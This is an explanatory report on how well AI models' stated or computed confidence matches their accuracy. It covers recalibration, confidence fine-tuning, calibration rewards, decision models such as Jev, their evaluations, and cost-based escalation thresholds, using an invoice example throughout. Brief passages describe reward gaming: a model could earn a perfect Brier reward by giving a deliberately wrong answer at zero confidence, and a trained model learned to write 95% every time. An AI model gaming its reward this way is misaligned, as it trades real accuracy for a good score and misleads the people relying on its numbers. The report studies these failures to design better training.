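| 0.95 | 100 | 85% | 0.85 |

The totals marked 0.80 were correct less often than those marked 0.70, so the method merges the two groups and assigns their combined accuracy to both. With more confidence levels, it repeats this until the corrected values never fall as reported confidence rises.

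Isotonic regression and temperature scaling don't add information about which answers are wrong. Isotonic regression can merge different confidence levels into one, but it never reverses their order. Temperature scaling preserves the order of the options within a question. For yes-or-no probabilities, it also preserves how answers to different questions rank by confidence.

The gain can also disappear on new material. Kumaran and colleagues fitted and tested their correction on separate questions from the same collection, so their result doesn't show whether the correction would work on another collection. A rule that lowers 0.95 to 0.85 might be right for clean PDF files but leave confidence far too high for stained receipts, since confidence usually falls too little on hard cases. A company should therefore fit and check the rule separately for each type of document, if it has enough labelled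 cases.

Miao and Ungar combined recalibration with their finding about activations. For each question, their probe estimates the model's accuracy, and isotonic regression corrects the estimate. The software then adjusts the model's activations so that the confidence the model writes moves towards the corrected estimate. On mathematics problems, expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen2.5-7B.

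This procedure takes a lot of computation because each final number is the average of 50 generated ratings. A company with access to the activations could record the probe's corrected estimate instead. The researchers showed that an adjustment calculated from mathematics problems also raises or lowers stated confidence on other question sets, but they reported better calibration only for mathematics.

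### Comparing an answer with its alternatives

A model asked how confident it is in a single answer may report high confidence just because the answer sounds plausible. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) therefore has the model produce plausible alternatives and rate each one separately. A second model estimates whether the alternatives differ from one another and contradict the original answer, so that two wordings of the same answer don't count twice. The method then scales down the original confidence according to the total of these ratings.

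If the model gives the Lindqvist total of 1,250.00 a confidence of 0.95 and the alternative of 1.25 a confidence of 0.60, the two add up to 1.55. They should add up to no more than 1, because at most one of the totals can be right. Dividing 0.95 by 1.55 reduces the confidence in the first total to 0.61. Under the thresholds discussed earlier, that is low enough to send the invoice to a person.

The method needs no labelled cases, so it can't become tied to one set of training questions. But it depends on the model finding the right alternatives. If the model never considers that the printed point might be a decimal point, the method can't correct for that possibility. The best evidence on several kinds of question comes from a simpler, related method. In Wang and Zhang's comparison, a list of candidate answers ranked answers somewhat better on average than a single stated confidence.

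### Fine-tuning on confidence

Developers can also train the model to write better numbers. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, have a model answer a question and then read its probabilities for every permitted confidence value, such as the whole numbers from 0 to 100. Their training loss, the tokenized Brier score, is

```
loss = Σ rᵢ × (y − i/N)²
```

Here rᵢ is the probability that the model writes the value i, N is the highest value, and y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The loss is the average Brier score over all the numbers the model might write. If the answer has a true probability p of being right, the expected loss is

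```
Σ rᵢ × (i/N − p)² + p(1 − p)
```

As with the ordinary Brier score, only the first term depends on the confidence. That term is smallest when the model puts all its probability on the permitted value closest to p. For an answer with a two-thirds chance of being right, that value is 67 on a scale from 0 to 100. Training requires only a record of whether each answer was right, so nobody has to supply the correct confidence.

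The researchers trained three models on HotpotQA and tested them on that set and four others. The table gives ECE before and after training.

| Questions | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (used for training) | 0.48 → 0.04 | 0.63 → 0.42 | 0.68 → 0.10 |
| TriviaQA | 0.19 → 0.04 | 0.43 → 0.35 | 0.37 → 0.17 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.38 → 0.20 | 0.48 → 0.35 | 0.57 → 0.27 |
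| StrategyQA (implicit reasoning) | 0.15 → 0.14 | 0.22 → 0.18 | 0.28 → 0.18 |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 0.19 → 0.13 | 0.13 → 0.13 | 0.29 → 0.21 |

For Llama and Ministral, some of the gain carried over to every new question set, but the amount varied from a large gain on trivia to almost none for Llama on StrategyQA. Qwen did not improve on arithmetic and remained poorly calibrated even on the questions used for training.

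#### A preregistered failure

Training a model to report its confidence can also make that confidence less accurate. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, registered a plan for training Gemma 3 4B, which reported nearly maximum confidence for 97.7% of its answers to trivia questions. The model answered each of 2,000 training questions ten times. The number of right answers determined the confidence it would be trained to state, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. The plan kept only questions whose most frequent answer was right, so that the model wouldn't learn wrong answers.

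AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509, and accuracy from 57.2% to 49.6%. The filter had removed almost all the low-confidence examples, so most of the remaining targets were near 95%, and the model could do well in training by writing 95% every time.

In a run that was not part of the registered plan, Cacioli repeated the training without the filter. AUROC rose to 0.774, but the model now gave almost every answer a confidence of either 5% or 95%. Of the answers marked 95%, 77.1% were right, as were 22.3% of those marked 5%. The confidence scores now helped separate right answers from wrong ones, but they were still 17 to 18 points too extreme at both ends. Accuracy on the trivia questions was 49.7%, so removing the filter had not recovered the lost accuracy.

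On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test that wasn't part of the training, AUROC rose only from 0.535 to 0.616. Accuracy rose from 54.2% to 77.4%, but Cacioli says this gain needs replication and may partly reflect a change in answer format. The result is exploratory and comes from one small model, but the original failure shows that a training set for confidence must include wrong answers with low confidence targets.

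### Reinforcement learning with a calibration reward

Damani and colleagues changed the reward itself. The model reasons, gives an answer, analyses its uncertainty and states a confidence c. With a equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

```
reward = a − (c − a)²
```

A right answer with a confidence of 0.9 earns 0.99, and a wrong one with the same confidence earns −0.81. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

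```
p − [(c − p)² + p(1 − p)] = p² − (c − p)²
```

The second term is zero only when c equals p, so reporting the actual chance of being right always gives the highest expected reward. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, reporting 0.60 gives an average reward of 0.36, while reporting 0.95 gives about 0.24. With honest reporting, the expected reward is p², which is highest for the answer most likely to be right.

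If the reward were only the negative Brier score, a model could get a perfect result by giving an answer that was certain to be wrong and reporting zero confidence. The first term of the reward prevents this by rewarding correctness. The same term would not prevent it with the logarithmic score, because that score penalises honest doubt more heavily. The table shows the expected rewards.

| Reward | Honest answer, 50% likely to be right | Deliberately wrong answer, confidence 0 |
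|---|---|---|
| Brier score only | −0.25 | 0 |
| Correctness plus logarithmic score | −0.19 | 0 |
| Correctness plus Brier score | 0.25 | 0 |

On HotpotQA, the model trained with the last of these rewards had an ECE of 0.03, compared with 0.37 for the model trained with the ordinary reward. Its accuracy was almost the same (62.1% compared with 63.0%). On the six other question sets, which contained new kinds of question, its ECE was 0.21. This was about half that of the untrained model, but an average error of 21 points is still large. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other.

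Training on mathematics gave a similar result, with an ECE of 0.10 on mathematics and 0.25 on other subjects. With a short stage of supervised training first, ECE on other subjects fell to 0.18, but accuracy on them also fell, from 50.9% to 43.8%.

Ma and colleagues found a more serious problem with combining accuracy and calibration in one reward. They show that, under certain assumptions, a small training step that makes an overconfident model more accurate also tends to worsen its calibration. This is consistent with the formula above, which describes the best final result rather than the training steps that lead to it. Their method rewards the reasoning and the confidence number separately. It scores the confidence number partly against the share of correct answers across several attempts at the same question, which varies less by chance than a single result.

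This reduced Qwen3-8B's average ECE across five mathematics benchmarks from 0.435 to 0.128. Accuracy matched that of ordinary training and was 4.3% higher than with Damani and colleagues' reward. Because the training also used mathematics, these results are weaker evidence about new kinds of question than the tests on other subjects.

Later work focuses on the narrow range of confidence values that models write. A model that almost always writes 95% rarely learns during training what reward it would have received for writing 60%. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) first teaches the model to use a wider range, using targets taken from its own repeated answers. This improved calibration and discrimination across 16 benchmarks. *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps a reward based on the Brier score but also uses confidence that the model expresses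 during its reasoning.

Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, found that models still used only a handful of values after calibration training, so many right and wrong answers had the same confidence. Their method stops asking for a written number. It reserves two tokens, H and L, and reads the model's probabilities for them after the answer:

```
confidence = P(H) / (P(H) + P(L))
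```

This resembles P(True), except that training gives the two tokens their meaning. The result can take any value between 0 and 1, and developers can adjust it directly instead of through a reward for sampled text. In tests on mathematics and code, the method had the best accuracy and calibration of those compared. But a company can use it only with a model trained this way and a service that returns the two probabilities. Success on mathematics and code also doesn't show that the number will be reliable for an invoice.

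## Are models built to return probabilities more reliable?

A decision model returns a probability for each option the caller lists, and no free text. The best-known one, TypeSafe's Jev, is often close to calibrated when choosing from a list, but not on every kind of question. Averaged over 33 datasets, its calibration was no better than that of an ordinary open-weight model whose option probabilities researchers read directly. Jev has clearer advantages in speed and price.

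### How a decision model answers

The caller sends a situation, called the state, and one or more questions about it. For the Lindqvist invoice, the state might contain the text of the invoice and the purchase order. The questions come in three types, shown here with invented answers:

| Type | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Does the total match the purchase order? | Yes: 0.93 |
| Choice | What should happen to this invoice? | Pay: 0.80, ask the supplier: 0.15, reject: 0.05 |
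| Score | How serious are the discrepancies, from 0 (none) to 2 (serious)? | 0: 0.70, 1: 0.20, 2: 0.10 |

The score is the average level, weighted by probability. Here it is 0 × 0.70 + 1 × 0.20 + 2 × 0.10, or 0.4.

Jev accepts up to 255 options in a choice and between 2 and 10 levels in a score. It answers each question without access to its answers to the others. It can't generate text, so it can't copy the total from the invoice, but it can choose between 1,250.00 and 1.25 if the caller lists both as options.

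For choices and scores, Jev also returns a number called confidence, which is not the probability of the chosen option. Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, give the formula from Jev's documentation:

```
confidence = (K × p − 1) / (K − 1)
```

Here K is the number of options and p is the highest probability. For the invoice, the confidence in "pay" is (3 × 0.80 − 1) / 2, or 0.70. The same probability would give 0.60 with two options and 0.78 with ten. Confidence measures how far p is from an even split, so a company that wants to test calibration should store p. A rule to pay at 0.75 or above would pay this invoice if applied to the probability but hold it if applied to the confidence.

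OpenAI's competing service also returns both a probability and a confidence. TuttoTech's *OpenAI lancia Decisions API* (2026) gives the example of a message from a customer who was charged twice. The model assigns it to billing with a probability of 0.95 and a confidence of 0.93. Jev's formula would give about the same confidence if the model were choosing among three or four departments, so OpenAI may use a similar formula.

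### What TypeSafe and OpenAI claim

TypeSafe opened early access to Jev in mid-September 2026. In *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, TypeSafe's founder, Almeida (2026), says the model uses a new architecture and a training method called Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions. "System One" refers to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's term for fast, intuitive thinking. Almeida promises answers in 70 to 500 milliseconds, priced at $0.042 per million input tokens with no charge for output.

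Almeida also writes that Jev's probabilities are calibrated, and explains this as "higher confidence means higher accuracy", which describes discrimination rather than calibration. System A, the invented invoice reader from the start, is poorly calibrated but would fit this description perfectly.

OpenAI announced its Decisions API on September 29, started a public beta on October 6 and opened the service to all customers on October 22, according to Mynavi News (2026). OpenAI's *Decisions*, a guide for developers, describes the same three types of question. The service runs on GPT-6 Luna, one of the company's language models. OpenAI's *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (2026) says the service returns decisions up to ten times faster than the same model does through OpenAI's usual interface.

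OpenAI adapted Luna to make it faster and cheaper instead of building a specially calibrated model, according to РБК-Украина's *OpenAI открыла новый API*, which summarises a TechCrunch report. The company plans to add specialised training later. A service that returns probabilities may therefore be an ordinary language model with a different interface.

### A valid choice can be wrong

Almeida's claim that Jev "can't" hallucinate is true if hallucinating means producing something outside the permitted answers. When the options are "pay", "ask the supplier" and "reject", Jev can't return a fourth option or a sentence that the accounting software can't read. The guarantee covers only the form of the answer, as with constrained decoding.

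Jev can still confidently choose the wrong option. Tang and Zheng cite a test of choosing software tools in which Jev's wrong choices had an average confidence of 0.778. Whether such an error counts as a hallucination depends on the definition, but the consequences, such as paying the wrong invoice, are the same.

The clearest test is to leave the right answer off the list of options, as Sharma and colleagues did in TypedBench, their benchmark for decision models. When Jev had no way to decline, its confidence was nearly as high as when the right answer was available. When they added "none of the above", Jev chose it only about half the time, while the open decision models chose it at least three-quarters of the time. Jev did better on CLINC150, a set of customer requests with 150 possible purposes. Deußer and colleagues included an option for requests that fit none of these purposes, and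 Jev correctly identified 77.6% of those requests. OpenAI recommends including a fallback such as "other", according to TuttoTech, but a company can't assume that the model will use it whenever it should.

The answers to separate questions can also conflict. In TypedBench, Jev correctly marked some requests as breaking a policy, then rated the severity of a third of them as zero.

### The Bonn evaluation

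Deußer and colleagues, most of them at the University of Bonn, tested Jev on 37 public datasets. The datasets included film reviews, customer requests, exam questions, harmful messages and contract clauses, and together covered more than 200 language varieties. The researchers wrote one request template for each dataset, tried it on 20 examples and then left it unchanged. The evaluation took 346,009 requests and cost $9.15.

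Jev got 95% to 99% right on tests of film-review sentiment, everyday situations and school science. It did worst on tests with noisy labels and in languages with little written material. When identifying the emotion in a message, it matched the reference label 58.5% of the time, but those labels came from hashtags. On a reading test, its accuracy was 97.2% in English and 37.4% in Nigerian Fulfulde.

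The calibration results depend on the type of question. For yes-or-no questions, the researchers compared the probability each model gave to "yes" with how often "yes" was right. The table shows the expected calibration error (ECE) for Jev and two open-weight language models.

| Type of question | Jev | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice (22 datasets) | 0.028 | 0.063 | 0.208 |
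| A single yes-or-no question (8 datasets) | 0.052 | 0.113 | 0.123 |
| Many yes-or-no labels in one request | 0.168 | 0.119 | 0.161 |

The error of 0.028 comes from pooling 279,925 answers, 63% of them from three large datasets. Giving each dataset equal weight raises the average to 0.061. Jev's average confidence was higher than its accuracy on 20 of the 22 datasets, and the error was largest where accuracy was low, reaching 0.279 on the emotion test. Jev therefore has much the same weakness as the language models described earlier, whose confidence falls too little on hard questions.

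On single yes-or-no questions, Jev gave "yes" an average probability of 0.465, while 51.8% of the answers were yes. Jev therefore leaned towards "no", since any probability missing from "yes" goes to "no". The researchers describe this less exactly as slight underconfidence.

Jev leaned strongly the other way, toward "yes", when the researchers asked about many labels at once. Some requests asked separately about each of 28 emotions, and others about eight types of unfair contract clause. The average probability of "yes" was 0.209, but only 4.1% of the labels applied. At these rates, a company that checked each invoice for 20 possible problems would expect about four per invoice, when there was usually one or none. Jev answers each question in isolation, so it cannot use the fact that most of the labels must be wrong.

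These probabilities still ranked the labels well. For the unfair clauses, AUROC was 0.994, so a better threshold could correct many of the decisions. The researchers used 1,000 other examples to choose a threshold for each type of clause, which raised the F1 score from 0.50 to 0.75. F1 combines the share of flagged clauses that were unfair with the share of unfair clauses that were flagged. The same procedure did not improve the results on a set of German contract terms, where the model had to find legally void clauses. Jev's AUROC there was 0.784, and no threshold could separate the void clauses from the valid ones well enough.

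Jev's confidence also helped identify correct answers. On a set of bank customers' requests, 79.7% of all its answers were right, compared with 96.3% of the half with the highest confidence.

The researchers also had Jev choose every action in text-based games. It completed 35% of one set of household tasks, compared with 54.5% for Qwen, and 42% of a set of adventure games, compared with 51.1% for Qwen. Jev often repeated actions that had no effect. In a game about crossing a slippery frozen lake, it almost never moved away from the goal to avoid a hole.

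#### Reading probabilities from an ordinary model

Deußer and colleagues gave Qwen and Gemma the same states and questions as Jev. They labelled each option with a single-token code, such as A or B, and told the model to reply with only the code. Without letting the model write any text or reason first, they read its probabilities for the next token, kept the ones for the codes and rescaled them to add up to 1. Qwen typically gave the codes 99.7% of its probability, so rescaling changed little.

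Jev scored higher than Qwen on 27 of the 37 datasets, lower on nine and the same on one. Jev led on all 11 datasets where the difference was larger than the margins of error. It also scored higher than the much smaller Gemma on all 37.

The two models were closer in calibration. Averaged over the 33 datasets that contained a choice or a yes-or-no question, ECE was 0.074 for Jev and 0.075 for Qwen. Jev had the lower error on 19 datasets and Qwen on 12, with two ties. Qwen's confidence was also nearly as good as Jev's for selecting answers. On the bank requests, the more confident half of Qwen's answers was 94.5% right. On a difficult test of logical inference, the more confident half was 88.0% right for Qwen and 86.9% for Jev.

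#### Possible exposure to the test questions

On the exam questions in MMLU, Jev did better on subjects that need calculation (94.3%) than on the others (91.3%), even though TypeSafe lists arithmetic among its weaknesses and it produces no intermediate steps. It got 99.0% of college physics questions right. Both open models did worse on the calculation subjects than on the others, Qwen by 8 points and Gemma by 15. Jev also did worse on calculation subjects in C-Eval, a similar exam in Chinese.

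One explanation is that Jev's training data contained MMLU questions with their answers. The researchers first moved every option to a different letter, in case Jev had memorised answers such as "B", and its accuracy stayed at 94.3%. They then gave Jev only the subject and the options, in case it could recognise the right option without the question. Accuracy fell to 31.5%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

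Neither test rules out that Jev memorised whole questions with their answers. Changing the numbers in the questions would test this more decisively, but the researchers left that to future work. They consider exposure the most plausible explanation and advise caution about Jev's results on other old English tests too. MMLU supplied only about 5% of the answers behind the ECE of 0.028, so dropping it would barely change that figure. But if Jev had also seen other datasets, its calibration on new material could be worse.

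### TypedBench

Sharma and colleagues avoided this problem by generating new questions with a program. Each question states a rule, and the program works out the right answer from it. One rule gives a support ticket a priority from 0 to 4. The priority starts at the urgency of the problem and rises by one point if the customer is angry and by another if the customer is on the enterprise tier. In one question, an enterprise customer writes angrily, asking to change an email address. That request has an urgency of 1, so the right priority is 3.

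The researchers tested Jev, two versions of the open model Laya and three sizes of Kev, an open model based on Qwen3.5. Jev applied the priority rule best and was never off by more than one level, but its accuracy varied by 24 points when the researchers reworded the rule. On emails, Jev scored 23 points lower when asked "Is it safe to treat this message as genuine?" than when asked directly whether the message was phishing. These results are an important exception to Almeida's claim that Jev returns similar answers for similar inputs.

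Jev was underconfident on every question in the main calibration test. Among four further sets of generated questions, it was overconfident on one, which asked what kind of harmful intent a message showed.

The researchers then removed the line giving the customer's tier, so that two priority levels fitted the ticket equally well and each should have received a probability of about 0.5. Jev gave its preferred level 0.89 on average, while the figures for the Kev models ranged from 0.28 to 0.51. Jev was therefore too confident here, although it had been too cautious when the ticket settled the answer. Even if a missing tier suggests an ordinary customer, which would justify some preference for the lower level, an average of 0.89 is a strong conclusion to draw from a missing line.

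#### When caution is expensive

Underconfidence can lead to bad decisions when some errors do more harm than others. Suppose missing a phishing email does 20 times as much harm as a false alarm. If p is the probability that an email is phishing, flagging it is worthwhile when 20 × p is greater than 1 − p, or when p is above 1/21 (about 4.8%). Jev gave nearly all legitimate emails a probability above that threshold, so the rule flagged 498 of 500 emails, although only about half were phishing.

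Something similar happened with ticket priority when the penalty for setting the level too low was twice the penalty for setting it too high. Taking Jev's top answer gave a total penalty of 1,080 units per 10,000 tickets. Using all its probabilities to pick the level with the lowest expected penalty raised the total to 2,300, because this moved many correctly labelled tickets up a level. For the middle-sized Kev model, which was less accurate, the same method cut the total from 8,980 to 5,000. A company should compare both methods on its own cases before it builds penalties into a rule.

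### Why the two evaluations disagree

Jev was mostly overconfident on the Bonn choice questions and mostly underconfident in TypedBench. The hard-easy effect probably explains much of this difference. Jev was nearly perfect on several of TypedBench's questions, which left little room for overconfidence. An update can't explain the difference, because both teams tested version 1.13.0.

The answer keys differ as well. Many of the Bonn labels came from people or hashtags, and errors in those labels make models look more overconfident than they are. TypedBench avoids such errors by calculating its labels from the rule.

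The teams also judge calibration by different standards. Sharma and colleagues compare each ECE with its null ECE, the value expected from chance alone, while Deußer and colleagues report only the ECE. With almost 280,000 answers, chance would produce an ECE of only about 0.002, so their ECE of 0.028 is also many times its null value. An average gap of 2.8 percentage points can still be small enough for many purposes.

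Finally, the Bonn team used one wording per dataset, so it could not have found the 24-point range. It also could not easily have removed the deciding evidence, because public datasets don't mark which line decides the answer. TypedBench's texts come from templates, which don't include all the ways that real invoices vary. A small classifier trained on similar examples got every support-ticket and phishing question right. For a company with ordinary documents and one settled wording, the Bonn figures are probably the better guide to average calibration. TypedBench is better evidence of what can happen when the wording changes or a document lacks the deciding fact.

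### Is the new design responsible?

If Jev does better than another model, the cause could be its size, its training data, its training method or the way it returns probabilities. To isolate the effect of how it returns probabilities, a researcher needs two models that are alike in everything else. One has the decision model's readout, which turns the model's internal state into probabilities for the options. The other is an ordinary language model, and the researcher reads its token probabilities for the same options directly.

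Tang and Zheng looked for such comparisons in 28 papers posted between September 19 and 24, 2026. Of the 27 that evaluated a model, 21 didn't compare it with option probabilities from an ordinary model, and one was unclear. The other five found no independent advantage in accuracy:

- Ren and colleagues trained two versions of one model to detect scam calls. AUROC was 0.972 with the decision readout and 0.950 with ordinary token probabilities. Combining three training runs of the first version gave 0.974, and even that lead was not statistically significant. After temperature scaling, both versions had an ECE of 0.050.
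- Yu and Yao gave a model for images a dedicated readout and got the same accuracy, 76.1%, as with its ordinary one.
- Zhou and colleagues found that reading the option probabilities gave the same answer as generating text whenever the text was valid.
- Ibrahim and Zaki compared open decision systems on social-science texts. The one with the best median score was an ordinary model with four billion parameters and no special training, read through its option letters.
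- Xu compared the two approaches on the same model. The decision interface did not make its answers more stable when the surrounding text changed, and its lead in accuracy was mostly confined to choosing tools.

Five papers on different tasks are too few to prove that the readout never helps. None of them could include the comparison for Jev, because TypeSafe keeps Jev's architecture and training data private. The Bonn study, which came too late for the review, provides the missing baseline for Jev but uses different models. It shows that Jev is more accurate than Qwen on many tasks, but not why. In TypedBench, two ordinary language models whose probabilities were read from their option letters came close to Jev on phishing but not on ticket priority, so Jev has some advantage in applying rules. Either its training or its readout could explain that advantage.

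The papers give firmer evidence for Jev's speed and low price. Most reported a median response time between 0.15 and 0.45 seconds, and several found it tens to hundreds of times cheaper than the strongest language models. Claims that it matches those models often came from tests that were too easy, such as one in which Jev and several other systems answered all 20 questions correctly in every repeat. On a hard test of judging other models' answers, Jev scored 14.6 points lower than GPT-6 Astra.

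Ibrahim and Zaki also compared Jev's calibration with the stated confidence of language models. Jev did better than most of them but worse than the best three, and some cheap models overtook it after temperature scaling.

#### The 14-item checklist

Tang and Zheng turned the weaknesses they found into a checklist for future evaluations. The right-hand column shows how many papers met each item, out of those where the item applied and the text was clear enough to tell. Tang and Zheng left five items unscored because they couldn't judge them reliably from the papers' texts.

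| What an evaluation should report | Papers that did |
|---|---|
| A comparison with option probabilities from an ordinary language model | 5 of 26 |
| A comparison with a cheap text-generating model, if doubtful answers go to a second model | 1 of 5 |
| A comparison with a model trained for the task, if there is enough labelled data | 7 of 13 |
| How far models differ on the test, to show that it isn't too easy | Not scored |
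| Whether individual decisions are right or stay the same when requests are repeated, reordered or reworded | 17 of 26 |
| Whether decisions survive a change of option names | 1 of 27 |
| Where the data and labels came from, and whether the test is older than the model | Not scored |
| The exact model version and the date of the test | Not scored |
| Margins of error or significance tests for the main results | 15 of 27 |
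| Any prompts, comparisons or thresholds chosen after seeing the test data | Not scored |
| A measure of calibration, if the study uses the probabilities or calls them calibrated | 13 of 17 |
| Accuracy among the most confident answers, for each task | Not scored |
| Thresholds fixed in advance or fitted on separate data | 7 of 7 |
| Response times with and without stored answers to repeated requests | 3 of 20 |

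The item about option names matters because, in the test described earlier, Jev often followed an option's name instead of its definition. The last item can also change a conclusion. In one study, Jev's lead in response time shrank to less than a millisecond when the software reused answers to repeated requests.

The review covers only the first nine days after Jev's release, and nearly all its evidence about hosted decision models concerns one version of one product. Its counts describe how hurried researchers tested Jev that month. The checklist remains useful for longer because a company can ask a supplier for most of these items before buying.

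### The Decision Index

By the end of autumn, there were many more decision models, including ones from Perplexity and Cloudflare, and public rankings to compare them. Artificial Analysis describes its Decision Index as a combined test of document decisions and extraction, tool calling, knowledge, reasoning and invariance (whether answers stay the same when they should).

*Drex Max Named the Leading Decision Model* (Business News This Week, 2026) describes an index that combines decision scores from five tests with a separate symmetry score. The decision scores reward right answers and well-calibrated confidence and penalise confident errors, while the symmetry score measures consistency when questions are rephrased. This description comes from an announcement by Nace.AI, whose own model, Drex Max v1.1, ranked first on November 12. Its lead was small, since three models had a rounded score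 of 73.

In principle, the index covers miscalibration and sensitivity to wording, the two weaknesses that the Bonn evaluation and TypedBench found. But it combines accuracy, calibration and consistency into one number, so two models that score 73 may have very different calibration errors. A company choosing a model for its invoices would need to see each result separately.

The rankings also change quickly. When OpenAI opened its service to everyone in October, it ranked fourteenth on the Decision Index and eighth on the AIM System One Index, according to UA.News' *OpenAI opens Decisions API to all customers*. Liquid's D1 Ultra led the Decision Index, and Base Lab's Elephant-1 led the AIM index. Three weeks later, Drex Max was first on the Decision Index. OpenAI's lower rank is consistent with the report that it adapted an existing model without special calibration training, but a combined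 score isn't enough to confirm that this is why.

РБК-Украина reports that Almeida is sceptical of standard benchmarks and advises companies to test models on their own work. However, TypeSafe has since published its own ranking. It has also released an updated Jev that accepts images and conditional logic. The Bonn and TypedBench figures are for the earlier version, so a company that moves its invoice questions to the new one needs to measure calibration again, separately for each type of question.

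## What happens when decisions and statistics rest on the number?

When a company acts on a confidence number, miscalibration costs money. If the number is too high, software may pay invoices that a person should have checked. Small errors in thousands of such numbers can also add up to a badly wrong statistic. Showing people the confidence numbers has so far done little to improve their decisions.

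### A threshold based on costs

Suppose that checking an invoice total costs $3 and paying a wrong one costs $20. If a total has a probability c of being right, paying it unchecked costs (1 − c) × $20 on average. Checking it costs $3, assuming that the reviewer catches every error. Accepting the total is cheaper when

```
(1 − c) × error cost < review cost
c > 1 − review cost / error cost
```

The threshold here is 1 − 3/20, or 0.85. Box's suggested starting point of 0.90 would suit a company whose errors cost ten times as much as a review. If an error would cost $300, the threshold should be 0.99, so it makes sense to set a higher threshold for larger invoices.

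The rule is reliable only if the confidence is calibrated. In the earlier test of 100 invoices, the system gave 60 totals a confidence of 0.9, but only 45 of them were right. Since 0.9 is above the threshold of 0.85, the rule accepts all 60 without checking. At 0.9 confidence, six errors are expected, costing $120. The 15 actual errors cost $300, while checking all 60 totals would have cost $180. The true accuracy of 75% is below the threshold, so the miscalibrated confidence led to the wrong choice.

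Checking the other 40 totals, which had a confidence of 0.6, costs $120. Following the system's numbers therefore costs $420, compared with $300 for checking every invoice. Recalibration would lower 0.9 to 0.75, and a person would then check every invoice under the rule, so using the confidence would save nothing but would no longer cause a loss.

### Passing doubtful answers to a stronger model

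A company can also escalate to a more expensive model instead of a person. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested this arrangement, called a cascade, for judging which of two answers to a question is better. Jev judged each pair twice, once with the answers in each order, and the software averaged the probabilities for each answer. If the higher average was at least 0.9, the software kept Jev's verdict. Otherwise, GPT-6 Astra judged the pair without seeing Jev's verdict.

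| Test | Jev alone | Cascade | GPT-6 alone | Pairs escalated | Cost relative to GPT-6 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,610 pairs, calculated from stored verdicts | 90.9% | 93.4% | 92.5% | 31.5% | 41% |
| 510 of the same pairs, run live | – | 92.5% | 93.1% | 46.5% | 57% |
| 570 pairs from two new sets, run live | 76.1% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 74.2% | 76% |

The researchers fixed the threshold for the first test before looking at its results. The live rerun cost more because it contained a larger share of hard pairs. Its 0.6-point deficit is within the margin of error. Half of its verdicts arrived within 0.27 seconds, compared with 2.10 seconds for GPT-6 alone.

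The third test used a weak first model. The researchers had chosen stricter thresholds for it, 0.95 and 0.99, using 100 other pairs from each set. The cascade matched GPT-6 but saved only a quarter of the cost, because it escalated most pairs.

Escalation works less well when the cheap model is wrong but highly confident. In another test, Jev's error rate at a confidence of 0.9 or more was 1.5% when the better answer was written more elaborately, and 7.9% when the worse answer was written more elaborately. When models had to judge general responses without any reference text, Jev's confidence had an AUROC of 0.498, which is about chance, so no confidence threshold could have helped.

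Tang and Zheng report similar savings in other work. Cascades for labelling social-science texts matched a language model used alone at 27% to 56% of its cost. But only one study also tried a cheap text-generating model as the first stage, and that cascade was cheaper and no less accurate on an outside benchmark for software agents.

### Errors that both models make

Escalation can't correct an error that both models make. If both read the printed point in 1.250,00 as a decimal point, the record shows 1.25 whichever one answers.

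A cascade can be more accurate than its stronger model only through the answers it accepts from the cheap one:

```
gain in right answers = accepted answers that only the cheap model gets right
                      − accepted answers that only the stronger model gets right
```

When the models fail on the same cases, both terms are small and the cascade is about as accurate as the stronger model. On one set of 350 hard pairs, Li and colleagues found that Jev made 75 errors and GPT-6 made 15 of the same errors, so even someone who always knew which model to believe would get only 335 pairs right, or 95.7%.

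Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, found much more overlap between models' errors. They had models judge essays, chatbot replies and other texts against written criteria, and compared the verdicts with human ratings. They then took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of seven sets of texts, 84 in all. Three low-priced language models judged these cases, and 96.0% of their 252 verdicts repeated Jev's wrong answer. If the errors had been independent, about 50.3% would have done so.

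Paying more for the second model hardly helped, as higher-priced models from the same three companies repeated 94.8% of these errors. The low-priced models repeated a somewhat smaller share, 86.5%, of the most confident errors made by Perplexity's Decider, another decision model.

Some of these errors are debatable. Among texts rated by several people, 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors were on texts the raters disagreed about. The models may therefore share a reasonable reading that most raters rejected.

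The overlap limits what a cascade can gain. With Jev as the first model and thresholds chosen on separate data, the cascades beat the best single model by at most 1.5 points and did worse than it on six of nine sets. Yet on seven of the nine, a cascade could match the best language model for less than half its cost. Li and colleagues' cascade also beat GPT-6 by about a point at most. The evidence supports escalation as a way to save money, but gives little reason to expect it to outperform the best available model.

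### Choosing the threshold on separate data

A company that tries many thresholds on the same test invoices and keeps the best one will tend to pick one that did well by chance. Even if a system's true error rate on its most confident totals is 14%, a test of 20 such totals will show no errors about one time in 20. To find out how a threshold performs, the company has to test it on invoices that played no part in choosing it.

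Li and colleagues report a threshold that failed this test. They used 96 labelled pairs to find the cheapest threshold that lost no more than two points compared with the stronger model. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the stronger model, that threshold was 0.7. On new pairs, it gained 0.8 points on the easier of two benchmarks but lost 4.8 on the harder one, which had supplied only 32 of the 96 pairs.

A stricter rule allows for the small sample:

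```
d − 1.645 × s / √n ≥ −0.02
```

For each labelled case, the researchers score a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, then subtract the stronger model's score from the cascade's. These differences have average d and standard deviation s, and n is the number of cases. The left-hand side is a pessimistic estimate of the change in accuracy.

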